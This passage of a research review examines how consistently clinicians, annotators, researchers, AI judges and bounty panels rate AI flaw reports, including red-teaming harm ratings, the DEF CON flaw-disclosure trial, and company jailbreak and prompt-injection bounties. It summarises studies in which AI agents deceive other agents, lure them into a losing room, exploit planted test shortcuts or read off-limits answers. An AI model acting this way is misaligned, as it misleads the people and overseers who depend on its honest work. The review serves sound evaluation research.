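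Even so, the three clinicians were unanimous on only 75% of verdicts. When two of them differed, the most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the opposite ends of the scale. The scoring rule makes this likely because the worst item on a dimension determines the whole rating, so one ticked box can move a chatbot from the best rating to the worst. A panel that accepts or rejects a flaw report on a single criterion would face the same problem.

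There are other reasons for caution about the 0.77. The clinicians had training and received feedback after every 30 conversations. They all worked for Spring Health, which developed the rubric, and Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a shared culture could have inflated agreement. The conversations they rated also varied widely, with 31% of ratings at "best practice" and 24% at "high potential for harm", which tends to raise alpha. The study shows that colleagues can apply their employer's standard fairly consistently, but a vendor's panel might do the same with a standard that outsiders reject.

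### Trained annotators and easy refusals

The highest agreement among large studies comes from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful output. Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, collected 726 adversarial prompts from 26 experienced red-teamers and sent them to four models that handle text and images. Seventeen annotators gave 47,408 ratings on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful". Agreement (alpha) was 0.80 overall, but ranged from 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 0.82 for GPT-4o.

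These annotators were trained and were native speakers of US English. Neither this study nor its follow-up describes them as doctors, lawyers or security specialists, although the prompts covered illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Their results show that raters can agree without professional credentials, but not how far experts agree.

In the follow-up, *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) ran the same prompts on four successor models and had 12 annotators rate the new answers. They also reported how many ratings marked an answer as a default refusal, such as "I can't help with that", which counts as not at all harmful.

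| Model | Default refusals | All "not at all harmful" ratings | Alpha | Gwet's AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 81% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Qwen Omni | 40% | 66% | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 31% | 61% | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 13% | 89% | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| Pixtral 12B | 2% | 38% | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | 81% | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| Pixtral Large | 1% | 45% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
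| GPT-5 | 0.4% | 73% | 0.28 | 0.93 |

The three models that refused most often have the three highest alphas. Van Doren and Ford attributed the low agreement on Claude Sonnet 3.5 to its refusals, but GPT-4o refused about five times as often and had the highest agreement.

Refusals can raise agreement because almost anyone can recognise one. If two judges are each right 90% of the time about answers that engage with the prompt, and half of those answers are harmful, their kappa is 0.64. Adding an equal number of refusals, which both judges always score as harmless, raises kappa to 0.76, although the judges are no better at judging the other answers.

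Agreement also depends on how severe the harm is. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both received the lowest harm score in 81% of ratings, so the share of harmless answers cannot explain why their alphas are 0.94 and 0.36. When annotators did see harm, they rated it "mild" 21% of the time for GPT-4o and 57% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o tended either to refuse outright or to fail badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seldom refused, and most of its failures were near the line between harmless and mildly harmful, where annotators disagreed most often across all the models.

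Gwet's AC2, another chance-corrected measure, suggests far better agreement for the Claude models and GPT-5. It is less sensitive to a large majority of identical ratings, and it counts near misses as partial agreement. The high values show that annotators rarely differed by much when most of the answers were harmless. They are weaker evidence that a second panel would pick out the same few harmful answers.

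The alphas for individual models need careful interpretation. For the first four models, the two papers report the same number of ratings but different alphas (for example, 0.53 and 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 3.5). The follow-up may have treated refusals as a sixth level, below "not at all harmful". It reports 64% exact agreement on Claude Sonnet 3.5, but chance alone would produce about 80% on the five-point scale. If it did treat refusals this way, recognising them raised the alphas directly.

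### Physicians and lawyers

HealthBench, a test of medical AI answers that OpenAI published in 2025, has by far the largest set of expert judgements. Physicians marked whether an answer met a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians, most of them made in pairs. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Because they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, chance alone would produce about 65% agreement, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.36. OpenAI's own analysis found 55% to 75% agreement between physicians.

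The physicians' disagreements followed a different pattern from the psychiatrists'. Differences in leniency between physicians accounted for just 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the choice of criterion accounted for 15.8%. Nearly all the rest depended on the particular case. Because no physician saw the same case twice, this variation could reflect either considered differences or inconsistency. Replacing the strict graders would have made almost no difference to the rate of disagreement, which fell by 0.06 percentage points when Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers.

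Missing information made a larger difference. Physicians disagreed on 28% of cases where the prompt was vague or left out context that somebody could have supplied. They disagreed on 13% of cases where medicine had no settled answer, the same rate as for cases with no uncertainty. This fits B's remark about imagining different patients, and it suggests that flaw reports could reduce disagreement by asking submitters for context. The effect would be modest, however, because the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

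Smaller studies show that two doctors can agree closely on a narrow question. In *TAF-MED* (2026), two physicians labelled 1,200 answers to users who had said they meant to treat themselves. They chose the same label (safe, unsafe or an intermediate "leaky") 92% of the time, for a kappa of 0.86. After discussion, they classed 570 answers as safe, 582 as unsafe and 48 as leaky, yet 69 of their 94 disagreements involved the leaky label. Their agreement would probably have been much lower with more borderline answers.

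Specialists who agree closely can also miss the same flaws. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) describes two physicians who checked 234 answers from a medical model for signs that researchers had manipulated it. The physicians agreed closely (kappa 0.78), but they flagged almost nothing in the answers where one manipulation had made the model leave out a pathology.

Other clinical results fall between these. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), clinicians rating a health assistant came within one point of each other 63% to 93% of the time, depending on which quality they rated. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians and the author labelled 50 answers for appropriate uncertainty. Their agreement was substantial but uneven, and one clinician was noticeably stricter than the other.

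Comparable figures for lawyers or security experts judging harm are hard to find. The nearest legal example is *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), in which two annotators scored the quality of text an AI had extracted from court judgments. They gave identical scores 64% to 100% of the time, depending on the criterion, and AC2, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, never fell below 0.93. But they were grading how well written and how general the text was, and they gave most items the same high score, so the study offers little evidence about whether two lawyers would agree that a chatbot's advice was dangerous.

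### Which tasks produce agreement

Agreement is high when most answers are plainly safe or plainly bad, and when raters check for a specific behaviour. It is low when answers fall in the middle of the scale, when raters must supply missing facts about the user, or when the rubric leaves them to decide what a good answer should do. Seniority seems to matter less. The Appen annotators agreed more closely about GPT-4o than board-certified psychiatrists did about anything they rated.

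Where the cutoff is set can matter as much as any of this. In *Anecdoctoring* (2025), two human coders and an AI judge decided whether models had complied with harmful requests. Kappa among the three was 0.96 for the US sample and 0.65 for the Indian one, where one human coder was much more conservative. Lowering the minimum score that counted as a successful attack from 4 to 3 raised kappa for the Indian sample to 0.985. The coders evidently saw nearly the same differences between answers but drew the line in different places.

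*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that many took their criteria for harm from earlier datasets or automated judges without stating them. In the paper's own test of eight evaluators on identical outputs, the choice of evaluator and cutoff changed the measured success rate and, in one comparison, which of two models looked safer.

Agreement scores can also be low when raters have a written standard. *SpecEval* (2025) asked paid online raters whether 60 answers complied with model providers' published behaviour specifications, which is close to what a flaw panel does with a model card. Kappa was low, which the paper plausibly attributes to most answers being compliant.

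No study has varied these features one at a time. Bentley and colleagues used more concrete items than Jafari and colleagues, but they also had a wider spread of answers, ongoing feedback and raters from a single employer, so the effect of each is unknown. A useful next experiment would be to give the 30-item form to psychiatrists with no connection to Spring Health.

Specialists will probably find flaw reports about newer models among the harder ones to agree on. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, default refusals dropped from 63% of ratings to less than 1%, and agreement (alpha) fell from 0.94 to 0.28. Different annotators rated the two models, which may account for some of the fall. But judges also have far more to disagree about when a model tries to give a partial, careful answer to a dangerous question than when it refuses.

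## How far people agree that an AI agent deceived or cheated

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or placing orders. Some flaw reports allege that an agent deceived somebody or cheated at its task. Panels will probably find these reports harder to judge than reports about a single answer, because the evidence is a long record and words like "deceive" normally imply an intention, which nobody can observe directly.

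### Long records and hidden intentions

Evidence of cheating can be scattered through an agent's record. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents three machine-learning tasks, each with a planted shortcut that raised the visible test score but failed on hidden data. Two AI judges decided whether each agent had cheated. When both judges found cheating, the steps they cited typically covered 31% of the record. In one task, the final code never showed the cheating directly, and the cited steps covered about half the record.

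Intent is harder to judge. *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an open question whether anyone who sees only a model's text can tell that it knowingly chose to deceive. Researchers therefore rely on observable substitutes, which vary between studies. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines deception as introducing false information into another agent's reasoning, and counts a statement as a false claim if it contradicts the documents in the scenario. The researchers also asked the agent afterwards whether it had said anything it believed to be false, although an agent that has just misled someone may not answer reliably. Intent was hardly in doubt in these experiments because the agents had been told to deceive, but a flaw report will seldom include such an instruction.

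*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) uses a much broader definition of deception. In its game, four agents choose among four rooms. Three rooms hold food, which is worth more to an agent that doesn't have to share it, and the fourth is a "death room" where an agent loses a point. Only one agent knows which room that is. The paper classes that agent's behaviour as deceptive if it neither shares the information nor uses it to help the others, so staying silent can count as deception.

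By this definition, the informed agent behaved deceptively in 73% of 392 runs. In nearly all of these, it either proposed the death room to another agent or let another agent walk into it. Casey and colleagues classified only one run as a false statement about a room or the agent's own knowledge, and three as false offers to take the death room. Each run gets only one label, so some of the others may also have included a lie. A panel that required a false statement would probably still reject most of the cases they accept.

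"Cheating" is just as open to interpretation. Prasad and colleagues told their agents that the test answers were off limits, but in one task the agents often read them and used them to choose between models. The AI judges had instructions not to count this as cheating if it left no trace in the submitted solution and the solution did no better than chance on hidden data. A solution could also count as cheating without any deliberate trick, if ordinary tuning produced a score that fell sharply on the hidden data. A panel that regarded breaking an explicit instruction as cheating would judge the same records differently.

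### What human judges agreed on

Agreement varies widely between studies. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) asked people, before an agent had acted, what it should do. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated published experiments on deception, cheating and related behaviour.

| Study | Judges | Items | Question | Agreement |
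|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Two researchers who study AI deception | 600 scenarios | Is the model's stated thinking deceptive? Is its answer? | Kappa 0.87 for thinking, 0.84 for answers |
| Casey and colleagues | Three annotators | 24 game runs | Which kind of honest or deceptive behaviour did the agent show? | Alpha 0.71 |
| Pochampally | Three computer-science students | 156 scenarios | Should the agent act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse? | Alpha 0.44, or 0.54 for acting or not |
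| Uuk and colleagues | Three of the authors | 25 findings, each rated on three points | Is the experiment valid evidence of the behaviour? | Kappa 0.24 |

The two deception researchers had the easiest task. Their scenarios pressured a model to mislead someone, and usually stated both the truth and the lie that the user wanted. In one, a conference speaker who has never won a national academic award asks for a plausible one to list. They mostly had to check whether the model had gone along with the request, and they read one answer instead of a long record. The clinicians' 30-item form similarly produced good agreement because its items were about specific behaviour.

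Judges agreed less when an innocent explanation was available. For answers about education, kappa was 0.55, compared with 0.87 or more in each of the other four domains. These answers made up a fifth of the total but accounted for 26 of the 49 disagreements. Cai and colleagues explain that the judges had trouble telling strategic vagueness from the simplification that teaching requires. Real reports about agents will often raise the same doubt. If an agent's summary leaves out a failed test, judges may disagree about whether the agent was concealing the failure or just being brief.

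In *Four Bridges*, most of the disagreement came from two points in the rubric. Annotators differed over who had first proposed a plan that sent another agent to the death room, and over whether luring an agent there still counted if a warning followed. Under the rubric it did count, and such a run was "mixed". Clearer wording or more practice might remove such disagreements. The alpha of 0.71 is below Krippendorff's customary threshold, and it is imprecise because it is based on only 24 runs.

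Casey and colleagues also had to decide whether to judge an agent by what it wrote or by what the others received, because the game cut off long messages without telling the sender. In ten runs, a Claude model wrote a plan that assigned another agent to the death room, but the game cut that part off. The agent had lured someone if judged by its own text, but had only kept quiet if judged by what arrived. The choice changed only 13 of the 392 classifications, but a flaw panel would need a similar rule for attempts that fail.

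To judge whether an agent overstepped, a panel must first decide what the agent was allowed to do. Pochampally's results suggest that people differ on this even when the case is only a few sentences long. The three students all agreed on 79 of the 156 scenarios, split two to one on 70 and gave three different answers on the other 7. In 12 pairs of scenarios, the only difference was whether the user had asked for the action. In one pair, for example, an agent is about to move a meeting. The user told it to do so in one version, but asked only for a list of conflicts in the other. Across the 12 pairs, the share of votes for going ahead fell from 81% to 53% when the user had not asked for the action. The drop was 8 percentage points for one student and 58 for another.

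An agent that moved the meeting without being asked would therefore seem helpful to some judges and overstepping to others. This is indirect evidence about expert panels that judge flaws, because the students were not experts and were not judging deception. But the students had no part in building the benchmark, so they are more like outside adjudicators than judges who helped write the rules.

The way papers report agreement can make it look better than it is. *DECOR* gives the two overall kappas in its main text but the 0.55 only in an appendix. *Four Bridges* reports in its main text that annotators matched the AI classifier 85% of the time on average, but puts the alpha among the annotators themselves in an appendix. Individual annotators' match rates ranged from 75% to 96%. Researchers who find poor agreement may also revise their rubric until agreement improves, or not publish the figure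 at all, so published figures probably overstate agreement.

### Ruling on contested findings

Uuk and colleagues come closest to a panel ruling on disputed flaw reports. They took 19 studies, including several well-known demonstrations that models deceive people, resist being shut down or exploit flaws in how they are scored (known as reward hacking). Some of the studies bear on more than one behaviour, which made 25 findings to assess. Three of the authors independently rated each finding on three kinds of validity:

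- Construct validity is whether the experiment really measures the behaviour, for example deception and not the repetition of a learned pattern.
- Content validity is whether it covers all the important aspects of the behaviour.
- External validity is whether the result would hold outside the experiment.

Each rating was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority rating became the result. A fixed rule then turned the three results into a verdict. A finding was "speculative" if any result was "insufficient". Otherwise, it was "highly plausible" if at least two results were "reasonable", and "weakly plausible" if not. Findings against a behaviour got the matching "implausible" labels. The labels describe the quality of the evidence, not the probability that the behaviour occurs. Overall, Uuk and colleagues judged both deception and reward hacking weakly plausible.

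The three reviewers were unanimous on 45 of the 75 ratings, split two to one on 29, and each gave a different answer on the remaining one. Kappa was 0.24, which Uuk and colleagues attribute partly to 79% of all individual scores being "caution". They also report a value of 0.67 for Gwet's AC1, which is closely related to AC2. The reviewers agreed that most of this evidence deserves caution, but they agreed much less about which findings deserve a better or worse rating.

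The scores printed in the paper's appendix make it possible to calculate agreement for each kind of validity:

| Kind of validity | Unanimous | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | 13 of 25 | 0.38 |
| Content | 16 of 25 | 0.00 |
| External | 16 of 25 | −0.01 |

The reviewers disagreed most often about construct validity, which also produced the only two cases where one reviewer answered "reasonable" and another "insufficient". One of these cases concerned experiments by Lynch and colleagues (2025), which put 16 models in simulated crises. One reviewer rated the experiments "reasonable" as evidence of deception, one chose "caution" and one "insufficient", but all three chose "caution" when asked whether the same experiments measured self-preservation. Overall, the reviewers were unanimous in 10 of 21 ratings about deception, compared with 35 of 54 about everything else. These samples are small,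 but they are consistent with reviewers disagreeing unusually often about whether a behaviour is really deception.

Construct validity has the highest kappa despite this, because the reviewers used all three answers there and some of their departures from "caution" coincided. On the other two kinds of validity, nearly every split came from a lone dissenter, and two reviewers departed from "caution" together in only 2 of the 18 splits.

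These modest differences grow when the rule converts scores into verdicts. If we apply the rule to each reviewer's scores separately, all three get the same verdict on only 9 of the 25 findings, and kappa falls to about 0.07. This is mainly because a single "insufficient" makes a finding speculative, much as one ticked box could decide a whole rating on the clinicians' form.

Some verdicts also depended on whether reviewers voted on each question or on the overall verdict, as theory predicts. One reviewer rated one of the reward-hacking studies "insufficient" for construct validity, and another rated it "insufficient" for external validity. On their own scores, two of the three reviewers would have called the study speculative, but each objection was outvoted two to one, so the published verdict is "weakly plausible". Only one finding earned a "highly" label in either direction, as evidence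 against models' awareness of their own situation, and only one reviewer's own scores supported that label.

Uuk and colleagues tested how much their conclusions depend on strictness by imagining how a harsher and a more generous reviewer would label each behaviour. All eight behaviours they assessed changed label under at least one of the two. The harsher reviewer would rate situational awareness "highly implausible", and the more generous one would rate it "weakly plausible".

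Independent experts might agree even less than these three reviewers, who helped write the rubric, are all affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, and had seen some of the same AI-generated critiques of the studies. However, judging whether one agent misbehaved on one occasion is probably easier than judging whether an experiment supports a general claim about AI, so a panel with a specific record and a clear standard could agree more.

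### AI models as judges

People take a long time to read agents' records, so researchers often have AI models judge them instead. These judges tend to agree closely. Prasad and colleagues' two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, gave the same verdict in 94% of 1,258 runs (kappa 0.87). A third judge from another developer, GLM-5.2, had kappas of 0.87 and 0.93 with them. In *Four Bridges*, three model judges led to the same classification in 346 of 392 runs.

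The judges agreed this often partly because Prasad and colleagues told them which shortcut each task contained and gave them the scores on hidden data, which usually exposed the cheating. Agreement was much lower (kappa 0.52) on the task whose data contained no pattern to find. Claude flagged 12% of those runs and GPT-5.4 flagged 21%, because they differed on how large a gain could be luck. The models had to choose that threshold themselves, and human judges also diverge when they have to do this.

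Agreement between models could mean that they are accurate or that they make the same mistakes. Prasad and colleagues collected 31 labels from people who could not see the models' verdicts, and 25 of these were clear enough to compare. Each of the two models matched the human label in 19 of the 25 cases (76%). If their errors were independent, they would agree on about 64% of cases, and both would be wrong in one or two of the 25. They agreed on 23 and both contradicted the human label in five, as we would expect if their errors were correlated.

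Prasad and colleagues chose difficult cases for this test, so the models' accuracy across all runs is probably higher than 76%. Some of the human labels may also be wrong, and the paper does not report how far people agreed with one another. In the introduction, the researchers describe the judges as "validated against human annotations", which is generous given that the test used only 25 hand-picked cases. They are more careful in the appendix, where they say that the sample does not give an unbiased estimate of accuracy.

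Human annotators in *Four Bridges* used the same rubric as the AI classifier, and their average match with the classifier was 85%. This shows that the classifier applies the rubric much as people do, but it can't show that people with a different idea of deception would accept the results.

Cai and colleagues' results suggest that AI judges are particularly weak on longer exchanges. They measured how often a judge gave a deceptive item a higher score than an honest one, where guessing would achieve 0.5. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o scored 0.90 on single answers but 0.40 on 47 dialogues of up to ten rounds. Their own method, which checks each fact separately for omission or distortion, raised the dialogue score to only 0.65. Because 0.40 is below chance, the judge's definition of deception may have differed from the one used to label the dialogues, so it isn't clear how much of the drop was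 due to length.

Matching human labels does not prove that a judge is weighing the right things. Pochampally wrote a crude rule that checked for words suggesting risk or missing information. It matched the students' majority verdict on 69% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten AI models did. But its answer changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs of scenarios that differed by one important fact. Asking the AI models the same question in equivalent ways also changed how often they chose to act, by between 4 and 53 percentage points depending on the model.

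In the same benchmark, the ten models agreed with one another 79% of the time, both on scenarios where the students were unanimous and on those where the students split. The models' agreement therefore didn't indicate which cases people disagreed about. If a vendor let AI judges settle every report they agreed on and sent only the rest to a human panel, the panel might never see many of the reports that people would dispute.

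## What happened when real panels and companies ruled on AI flaws

When a panel rules on real flaw reports, money often depends on the verdict, and the judges may work for the company that built the model. Studies of paid raters leave out both factors. The best-documented trial of such a panel took place at the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2024 and tested Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, a process Cattell and colleagues had proposed earlier that year.

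### The process on paper

The submitter sends the vendor a set of inputs, the outputs that the model should not have produced, and an argument that they breach the model card. A single example is enough to file a report, which can then go through four steps:

1. The vendor checks that the examples support the claim, and rejects the report on technical grounds if they don't.
2. The vendor compares the behaviour with the model card, and rejects the report if the behaviour is out of scope or consistent with the model's stated intent.
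3. If the examples support the claim but the data are incomplete or flawed, the vendor can ask for more or reject the report on statistical grounds.
4. The submitter can appeal against any rejection to a panel of independent adjudicators.

Statistical rejections are the hardest for an outsider to check. Suppose a vendor promises in a model card that its chatbot will invent a court case in no more than 1% of its legal answers. A submitter asks 10,000 legal questions, gets 50 answers with invented cases and reports only those 50. The true rate is 0.5%, which is within the promised limit, and the vendor can show this with a fair sample of its own. But a vendor could also make the same argument against a valid report, and Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders might be unable to verify it.

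Their remedy is to let the independent panel ask for the vendor's data. The panel and the vendor then decide together whether the data are too sensitive for the submitter to see. If the data don't refute the report, the panel can recognise the flaw over the vendor's objection.

The panel also helps decide what the standard should be. When a report concerns a use that the card doesn't mention, the panel decides whether the use is common, weighs the harm and asks the vendor about technical constraints. It can then recommend accepting the report, changing the card or taking interim precautions. If the problem stays out of scope, the panel can still call for public disclosure.

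Only submitters can appeal, so the panel would correct a vendor's wrong rejections but never its wrong acceptances. That makes sense if vendors lean towards rejecting reports. It also means the panel would see only disputed cases. Cattell and colleagues expect vendors and submitters to settle the vast majority of reports themselves, so a low rate of agreement between vendor and panel on the appeals would be weak evidence about the rest.

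### Two days at DEF CON

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial from the vendor's side. Over two days, 495 participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and filed 200 flaw reports. The organisers paid $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. They gave participants plenty to report by making deliberately unachievable claims in the event's model card, including that OLMo supported all common uses of a language model.

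The panel judged each report on significance (is this important?), evidence (is this supported?) and consistency (does this violate the documentation?). These criteria roughly match three of the four questions in a flaw verdict. The rubric had no separate criterion for whether a failure was systematic or an expected error, yet the most common reason for rejection was that a report showed one example of a known kind of failure rather than a systematic flaw.

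Many participants came from computer security, where a single working attack can prove a vulnerability exists. They sent in single jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards by disguising what the user wants. In response, the panel changed its rules twice on the first day.

| Period | One successful jailbreak prompt | Evidence of systematic failure |
|---|---|---|
| Start of day one | Not enough evidence | Eligible for a bounty |
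| Later on day one | $50 if interesting | $500 |
| Day two | No longer eligible | $500 |

The $50 tier kept people interested, but it also let them mass-produce jailbreaks for money, so the panel withdrew it for jailbreaks. One security engineer was annoyed by the original refusals and again when the $50 awards stopped. After several discussions with the panel, he learned to demonstrate systematic failures, and he earned $2,350 in total, almost a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues think he would not have persisted without the early $50 awards. They recommend that vendors reward single examples, within limits, while aiming for systematic violations of the model card.

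The same people could therefore pay nothing for a prompt, then $50, then nothing again within two days, even if their view of what the model had done stayed the same. The second change was partly a response to the number of jailbreaks coming in, so a panel's strictness can depend on its workload.

Other disagreements would have been harder to settle with a rule. Most submissions tried to get harmful output past WildGuard, a separate safety filter, and the panel often had to judge whether the output was truly harmful. Sometimes this depended on why the user wanted the information, since refusing a person with a harmless purpose could be a mistake. The panel had to imagine the user, much as the psychiatrists rating mental health answers did. Laws and taboos also varied, and some depictions of religious figures, for example, are illegal in one culture and celebrated in another.

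It wasn't always clear which part of the system was at fault, either. While processing reports, the panel discovered that the event's software used the WildGuard filter more permissively than expected. When WildGuard detected harm, the software instructed OLMo to refuse but did not guarantee a refusal. A jailbreak could therefore expose a weakness in the model, the filter or the connection between them, and participants couldn't see how these were connected. McGregor and colleagues conclude that documentation should describe how the whole system performs.

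The factual questions were easier because the software recorded every prompt and output. Submitters could not hide the attempts that had failed to produce bad behaviour, and spot checks found several reports whose arguments contradicted their own data. However, submitters could not label each output as safe or unsafe, and McGregor and colleagues call this labelling the single most powerful feature they could add. Labels would also show anyone studying agreement whether a panel and a submitter differed over particular outputs or over what those outputs proved.

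### The report on legal advice

A participating policy researcher noticed that OLMo's model card, which claimed to cover all common uses, could be read as supporting legal advice. The researcher showed that OLMo readily gave such advice and sometimes invented parts of it. In response, the panel changed the model card to exclude legal advice.

The developer had disclaimed this use in other documentation, which the participants never saw. A panel using that documentation could have rejected the report as out of scope, while one using the event's card had good reason to accept it. The difference came from the choice of document, so legal expertise would not have resolved it.

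The report succeeded in changing the card, but this did not change how the model behaves. Anyone who reported the same behaviour the next day would have been describing an excluded use. McGregor and colleagues argue that the new wording makes harm much less likely among responsible users. That depends on people reading the card. A lawyer in a hurry may well not read it, and the paper doesn't test whether users do.

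They also suggest that a vendor without the expertise to judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting that use. Their own panel could consult legal experts, and they suspect it coped with all 200 reports partly because hackers tend to send in similar ones. The advice would spare panels from ruling on subjects they don't understand, but it would also make the definition of a flaw depend partly on whom the vendor employs.

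### The missing independent panel

Cattell and colleagues had announced that independent experts would mediate disputes at DEF CON. But McGregor and colleagues, who include two of the proposal's three authors, report that the adjudicators came from the Allen Institute for AI and its partner on safety assessment, UL Research Institutes. Volunteers and staff from the event's software suppliers supported them.

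Some volunteers acted as ombudspeople, who took the participants' point of view, explained what was wrong with a report and helped move it towards acceptance. The account doesn't mention any power to overrule the panel. It also mentions no independent panel or formal appeal, so an independent panel probably never met. The paper doesn't explain the change, but the organisers had only three months to plan the event.

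This informal help probably improved many reports, but it makes the verdicts harder to interpret. A submitter could discuss a rejected report, rewrite it and have it accepted, so the final verdict reflects the help as well as the original evidence. A submitter who gave up after the first rejection might have had an equally good case.

The paper doesn't describe two panels separately judging the same report, so the trial can't be used to measure agreement. It also doesn't give an acceptance rate, which the prize money narrows down only slightly. The security engineer's total included a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work and two $500 awards. If every other payment was $50 or $500, the organisers made between 20 and 110 of these smaller awards, which could fit a very strict panel or a fairly lenient one.

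Two new panels could still run the missing experiment by judging the 200 reports under one fixed set of rules, since Cattell and colleagues promised that all data from the event would be public. If each panel accepted 30% of reports and kappa was 0.52, as in the earlier example, the 95% margin of error for kappa would be about ±0.13, which is precise enough to tell moderate agreement from near-chance agreement.

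### One report, several recipients

Research on flaw reporting has since focused on getting reports to the right people. FLARE-AI, the shared reporting form from Longpre and colleagues, has six required questions and up to 30 in total. It produces a standard file that the submitter can send to several developers, security bodies and incident databases at once. It has no adjudication step, so each recipient decides for itself what to accept.

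The form should remove some accidental disagreement between panels. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version and how the user reached it, because one model can behave differently on a website and inside another company's product. Most existing systems collect only the model's name. Two panels given only that name might test different things without knowing it. The form also shows submitters the policies that the behaviour may violate, which gives adjudicators a standard to start from.

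A shared form could eventually supply the data that DEF CON did not, because several organisations would receive the same report and their responses could be compared. Developers' responses would need careful comparison, since each developer would be judging its own model under its own policies. Responses from security bodies and the people who run incident databases would be easier to compare, because both groups could judge the same report about the same model.

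For now, this comparison is only a possibility. When *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced the release of FLARE-AI in July, the system was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. Unless that changes, outsiders will not be able to make the comparison.

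### What the company bounties decide

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all pay outsiders for some kinds of AI flaw report. Each company decides for itself which reports earn a reward.

OpenAI (2026) announced a public safety bounty in March, with its own safety and security teams sorting the submissions. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the top reward at launch was $7,500 and that rewards are at the company's discretion. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, which works across many prompts. When Google's current scheme began, SecurityWeek reported that a single panel reviews all of the company's AI bounty rewards. Google's top reward is $20,000 before bonuses.

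| Programme | Who decides | What a report has to show | What doesn't qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI safety bounty | OpenAI's bounty teams | Usually plausible, material harm, or exposure of OpenAI's confidential information | Jailbreaks, outside occasional private programmes |
| Anthropic safety bounty | Anthropic, using an internal rubric | A universal jailbreak that reveals detailed, harmful biological information | Jailbreaks that work only for particular questions |
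| Google AI bounty | Google's reward panel | A security or abuse problem, such as altering a victim's data | Jailbreaks, alignment problems and hallucinations |

Most of these programmes would not accept a report that a model invents court cases. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* explains that Google's bounty does not cover hallucinations. Google directs reports about content to the feedback buttons in its products. Anthropic's safety bounty covers only biological jailbreaks. OpenAI might consider the report if it showed a direct path to user harm and a specific fix, but such a fix is hard to propose for hallucination. At DEF CON, however, a report about much the same behaviour led to a change in the model card.

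A rejection from a bug bounty programme is weak evidence that a behaviour isn't a flaw. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) reports that Google excluded jailbreaks from its programme, although its staff agree that they do real harm. It gives three reasons: most jailbreaks affect only the user's own session, duplicates are hard to identify, and the number of possible jailbreaks may be infinite. The second and third reasons are mostly about running a fair and affordable reward scheme. Google received more than 140 reports about generative AI in the programme's first year, and about one in six led to a fix or other mitigation. A panel asked only whether each behaviour was a flaw might have accepted many more.

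Narrow scope probably makes the remaining decisions more consistent, because many contested reports never reach the judges. But Brown and Jaycox report that Google's staff sometimes can't reproduce a problem even with a clear write-up and a screen recording. Related models respond differently, and later training can make an issue vanish and return. When staff don't see the problem, they can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong or the behaviour happens only about once in a hundred tries.

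If the behaviour happens in 1% of attempts, a team that makes 100 attempts has a 37% chance of never seeing it. Two teams that each make 100 attempts have a 46% chance of disagreeing about whether it happens at all. A team needs about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

OpenAI deals with this by setting a minimum success rate for one kind of report. If the report describes an attacker's hidden text hijacking a user's AI agent, the attack has to work at least half the time. Suppose an attack really works 60% of the time and two teams each try it ten times. They will disagree about 28% of the time on whether it meets the threshold, but only about 3% of the time if each team tries it 100 times. More testing can settle almost every case except those where the true success rate is very close to 50%.

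That makes the rule consistent, but the threshold may still be too high. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that 50% is far too demanding because a dangerous failure can do serious damage even if it happens once. This is a strong objection for severe harms. An attack that works 5% of the time would fall short of OpenAI's threshold, but an attacker who tried it on a thousand people would succeed about 50 times.

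A fixed pass mark can still leave much to the judges. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all ten biological and chemical safety questions. Two panels might disagree on whether an evasive or partly wrong answer counted. OpenAI also kept discretion over smaller awards for partial successes. Anthropic uses a sliding scale based on how detailed and accurate the answers are, which avoids a sharp cutoff but gives judges more room to differ over the size of the award.

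Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic's participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, and without permission they can't publish the test questions or any jailbreak they find, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic has good reasons to keep such material secret, but under the same terms a second panel can review the decisions only if Anthropic invites it.

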